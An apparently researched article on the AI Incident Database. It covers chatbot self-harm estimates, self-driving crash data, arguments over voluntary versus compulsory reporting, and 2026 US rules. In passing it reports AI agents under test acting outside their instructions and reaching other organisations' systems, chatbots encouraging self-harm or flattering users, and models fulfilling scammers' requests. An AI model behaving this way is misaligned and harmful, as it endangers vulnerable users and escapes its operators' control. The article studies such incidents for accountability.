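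Their main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry contained. The total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

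Two entries account for almost the entire jump. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Six of the remaining ten entries describe individual cases, three report safety tests, and one concerns a warning from psychologists. The rise in the OECD monitor's matches, from eight to 77, was also misleading. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

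For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used figures published by OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all US chatbot users and estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's assessments of its models' responses, they estimated that 2.4 million of these conversations went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure had tripled while harm had grown by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

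They classified the trajectory as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the model gave a probability of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to no classification. They estimated that the number of bad responses still rose by 1.6 million, so the label is easy to misread as good news.

The result also relies heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of undesired responses, so all of the improvement per conversation comes from that assessment. They assumed that other chatbots improved at the same pace. That is a large assumption for fictional-character services, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying those services separately. The AI Incident Database contributed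 very little to the final numbers, since even its highest count for 2025 is less than 3% of the estimated total.

The method works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose their attacks and failed attacks go unreported. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Scams were the largest group in Atherton's summer roundup, so the method is currently least useful for the kind of incident the database adds most often.

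### A test against California's crash reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also co-written by McGregor, examines what experts could conclude from incomplete records, as health agencies do during an epidemic. It describes six phases for a type of harm: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a persistently high level without effective controls, a persistent but controlled level, and finally rare cases under effective controls. It uses a statistical model to correct the incident data for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, and then to suggest a phase.

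Abraham and colleagues tested the database against better records on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing such cars to report collisions within ten days and to disclose their annual mileage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between these reports and the database's incidents was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Allowing for delays in press coverage did not raise the correlation much. The phases assigned from the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

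During the period with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incident count. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so these data can't establish that the cars became safer.

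They conclude that a model working from the database alone is not enough, and that experts should make the judgement with its help. As an example, they read the incident reports for signs of new deployments and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The last two roughly match changes in the state's crash data. However, this was a single example by people who already knew the industry's history, not a blind trial with a panel.

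A second case, on deepfakes, depended even more on judgement. No official figures exist for how many deepfakes people make, so the paper uses the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. The model detected a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Under the six-phase rules, the recent period was classified as persistent but controlled. Abraham and colleagues replaced that label with "Endemic Unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had lowered the overall risk.

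## Do the people who run it think incident reporting makes AI safer, and are they right?

Sean McGregor started the database so that companies would stop repeating one another's mistakes, and he still believes that shared records of failure make AI safer. Heather Frase, who now sits on the Collaborative's board, has also argued for sharing these records, but wants governments to make some reporting compulsory. Experience in transport and medicine offers some support for their view. There is much less evidence for AI, and no study has shown that companies repeat fewer failures because the database exists.

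### Why companies and governments hold back

In June 2026, after eight years of work on the database, McGregor wrote on its blog that the effort was "likely at an impasse". McGregor still thought the original argument held, but the database was supposed to be one of many, with companies and governments keeping their own records and exchanging them. This has not happened in the way the founders hoped.

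Plenty of organisations could take part. In the May 2026 talk at NIST, the US standards institute, McGregor counted more than 100 that work on related problems, including about 23 in incident reporting and 19 centres where industries share information about security threats.

Companies know the most about their own failures because they have the engineers and the operational details. But an incident record describes harm, which anyone suing for damages has to establish, and a company may have to hand over its internal records in a lawsuit. The more honestly a record explains the cause of a failure, the more it helps the person suing. McGregor pointed to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies do collect user complaints and reports of bugs and model flaws, which serve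 some of the same purposes without being called "incidents".

Governments collect data on plane crashes, side effects of medicines and dangerous consumer products. They have no such tradition for software, and McGregor thinks they hesitate because the data could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. Collecting security data is easier because most people accept that sharing information about software vulnerabilities helps businesses and the public.

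McGregor therefore recommended that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For instance, after a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the engineers might receive a rule about dosage questions but not a memo about the patient. McGregor and the organisation Arcadia Impact are working on how to do this. McGregor also recommended that governments begin with AI security incidents, in which the AI system is the target of an attack, and move on to other harms once they have the capacity.

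The advice to companies is practical, but it gives up much of the original aim. A requirement that stays inside one company may make that company's products safer, but its competitors learn nothing from it. McGregor also encouraged company lawyers to see incident reporting as the best way to support the claim that their technology is broadly getting safer. That assumes the technology is getting safer, and the self-driving car and chatbot studies found that incident records alone can't show whether it is.

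The advice to governments is more convincing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. So there is some sharing between competitors, and it covers security and public safety, as McGregor would predict. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement.

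### Reporting without blame

McGregor ended the June post by calling for "blameless incident reporting". In aviation, McGregor wrote, people report failures because they know the system exists to prevent a recurrence, and the first time something bad happens is a chance to learn.

Victims may see it differently. Someone the police arrested because of a faulty face recognition match needs to know what went wrong in order to sue, and may have much less evidence if the company's lawyers have shaped its records to avoid liability. The post doesn't discuss how injured people would get compensation.

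Lawsuits can also lead to safer practice. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines how companies and others responded to incidents in the database. Detroit's police changed their use of face recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. In seven of the incidents with recorded responses, a large technology company had both built and run a system that harmed its users. Legislators held the company to account in three of these, and the responses to the other four were mostly insubstantial. These are small numbers from a skewed collection, but they suggest that publicity without legal pressure often achieves little.

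Others disagree about McGregor's premise that reporting increases a company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued that a well-designed system lowers the risk. She said that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and one that reported incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to litigation, and that sweeping requirements could burden developers without producing much useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

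Both could be right about different companies. A report helps a company that fixed a problem quickly and hurts one whose engineers had known about it for months. So the companies with the worst records have the most reason not to report, and a purely voluntary system would tend to miss them.

McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. This gives careful companies a good reason to want reporting, but reporting protects them only if careless companies report too. It is therefore a better argument for compulsory reporting than for the voluntary start that McGregor favours.

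A compromise might protect the act of reporting without excusing the harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. It also matters who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a RAND review of nine safety-critical industries, distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies, and considers whether people who report incidents should be anonymous. Companies may be more candid with an agency that can't fine them. But a safe harbor that also blocked victims' lawsuits would put the burden of everyone else's learning on the victims.

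### What a security-first system would miss

In the NIST talk, McGregor illustrated a security incident with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist and antisemitic messages in 2016. The "good morning" arrest would not qualify, because nobody attacked Facebook's translation software. The discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not qualify either.

In later work, Kornilova, McGregor and colleagues explain why security methods suit such cases badly. A flaw in ordinary software exists before anyone exploits it, so a catalogue can list it in advance. But a hiring model trained on biased data accurately reproduces the patterns in that data, so it "isn't malfunctioning". It does harm only when an employer uses it to choose people.

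McGregor's first answer is that security is only the starting point. McGregor also argued at NIST that deliberate misuse becomes a security matter when the provider has put limits on a model. If a hosted model is supposed to refuse a scammer's request but fulfils it, that is a security incident. Some of the many scams in the database would then count, though not those that use freely downloaded software without limits. Finally, governments use a great deal of AI themselves, so they have their own interest in records of malfunctions. The Dutch scandal supports this last point well.

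Governments may still not take the second step. McGregor acknowledges that the US consumer safety agency had to fight for its power to collect and publish data on product hazards, and that this power is still contested. In an earlier piece for the OECD, McGregor and Kathrin Grosse argued that security and general safety specialists have different priorities and methods, and that imposing one group's norms on the other slows adoption. If so, a reporting system built for security may be hard to extend to discrimination later. Governments could make this easier by designing the system for both from the start, even if they collect only security data at first.

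### Frase's case for compulsory reporting

Frase set out a broader plan before joining the board. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and could voluntarily report others that the rules didn't cover. The public, journalists and watchdogs would report incidents through a third channel.

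The AI Incident Database belongs to the third group. Dixon and Frase called citizen reporting "invaluable, but insufficient", because nothing ensures that volunteers will catch every incident. They also found that the database and its closest counterpart, the AIAAIC Repository, defined harm differently and collected different details, which made them hard to compare.

Dixon and Frase drew their evidence from other industries. In US healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents, and states adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, so the results were hard to combine. In transport, investigators look for root causes and recommend safety measures. Dixon and Frase also cite evidence that compulsory reporting is associated with higher reporting rates, a better safety culture and significantly fewer adverse events. This is encouraging, but places that adopt such rules may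 also be improving safety in other ways.

McGregor and Frase draw different lessons from cybersecurity. McGregor sees it as a field where governments and companies already cooperate. Dixon and Frase emphasise that voluntary sharing left gaps, which the US government then tried to close with mandates. A 2022 law, for example, calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

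Dixon and Frase also wanted a single authoritative classification system that allowed for differences between industries. The AI Incident Database uses several taxonomies side by side, which suits a public catalogue of disputed events. But a regulator comparing hospitals with banks needs everyone to fill in the same fields.

McGregor's approach is easier to get through a legislature, but Frase's would produce better data. Some compulsory reporting seems necessary for serious harms, because the least careful companies are the least likely to report voluntarily.

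### Has the database changed what people do?

The clearest evidence of an effect on individuals comes from *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023), which tested an 80-minute class activity at Carnegie Mellon University. Students explored ten incidents each, chose one to analyse, and then worked in teams to find and submit an incident that the database lacked. They answered questionnaires before the class and within three days after it. Thirty-six students completed at least one questionnaire, and 30 completed both.

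Two-thirds of the students said the activity had increased their motivation for the course, and none reported a decrease. After the activity, more students chose safety and accountability as the most urgent values in the use of AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy and transparency. Five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the 20 without it.

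The study had no control group. Two of the researchers also taught the course, so students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The study measured attitudes over a few days, so it doesn't show whether anyone went on to build a safer system.

Feffer and colleagues think that failures recur largely because developers don't know about earlier ones. They give the example of Google's software labelling Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelling Black men as primates in 2021. But someone at Meta had very likely heard of the Google case. Developers can know about a failure and still lack a good fix, or a strong enough reason to delay a product, so a catalogue of incidents helps most when the cause is ignorance.

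A more practical obstacle is that busy teams don't search for old incidents. Trustible, the database's sponsor, built a matching tool for its customers to address this. Kornilova and colleagues describe how a language model writes a short statement of what the system in each incident was meant to do, as if it hadn't launched yet. The model writes a similar statement for each of a company's own AI uses, and software compares the meanings of the statements. A company with one coding assistant can therefore get a warning about a different assistant that produced unlicensed code.

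This is a sensible way to use the database, but the post doesn't report how many matches were useful or whether any customer changed or cancelled a system because of one. That evidence would be valuable, and Trustible is well placed to collect it.

Richards and colleagues come closest to testing the original mission, and they accept that the database falls short of it. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. The editors had begun tagging official responses in 2023, partly hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. None contained enough technical detail for another company to learn much. This supports McGregor's view that companies won't volunteer such accounts, although it can't show that fear of lawsuits is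 the reason.

Richards and colleagues found the database more useful for studying what happens after harm. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, which mostly involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the collection but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Those responses came mainly from victims, campaigners and lawmakers. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, a student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and state lawmakers promised new legislation. The database gathered these reactions, but there is no sign that it caused them.

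The database may have had more influence on definitions. McGregor says that the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on earlier work that the database's team contributed to, and that the framework prompted work at ETSI and ISO on standards for incidents. McGregor belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, so this is an insider's account, but it is plausible given how early the database began. Shared definitions make records easier to combine, but they don't prevent failures by themselves.

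### The rules in late 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at several laboratories acted outside their instructions and reached other organisations' systems, which made incident reporting more urgent for governments.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports to authorities, but only for the most serious or safety-critical incidents. According to GovAI, California officials said that one of the year's best-known breaches did not meet the state's threshold. The developer did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect those decisions to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

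New York's RAISE Act also covers the most advanced models and creates an office to monitor incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for what an incident report should contain. They also warn that developers can't easily observe incidents involving models that other people download and run. They recommend that everyone in the supply chain report incidents, and that reports be made easier to file.

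In Congress, H.R. 9333 follows McGregor's preference for a voluntary start. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would set up a voluntary programme and support common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. The committee announced in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* that it had passed the bill, but the full House would still have to vote on it.

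H.R. 9477 is closer to Frase's position. According to the bill-tracking service PRIA, the bill would give developers seven days to report an incident after learning of it, or less in urgent cases. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows one Republican sponsor and no progress since the bill went to committee in June. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

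The White House moved faster. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It then put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process.

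A day after that appointment, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance. It covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The agencies also included near misses, and they ask companies to preserve evidence and look for root causes.

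McGregor was partly right about where governments would begin, since security agencies took the lead. But they started with cases in which the AI system causes the problem, whereas McGregor defines a security incident as one in which the system is the target. The guidance still doesn't cover discrimination or everyday errors.

Liability also remains a problem. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Even if agencies agree, that wouldn't stop private lawsuits, which are McGregor's main concern. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when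 and what to report.

### Why news reports are not enough

GovAI's brief argues that reporting an incident is only the first step. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing or internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure and share the lessons, and someone would check that they had made the changes. Dixon and Frase made a similar case in 2024 for an independent agency, and suggested that AI systems carry something like a flight recorder to capture technical details when an incident occurs.

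The AI Incident Database can't do this work, because its editors have no power to demand a company's logs or interview its engineers. An article may establish that an agent broke into another company's systems without explaining which safeguard failed.

Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The study could identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the company's structure and culture, because official investigators had published detailed findings. Few incidents in the database have such findings. If governments set up investigations of AI incidents, the editors could add the results under the existing incident numbers, giving engineers much more to learn from.
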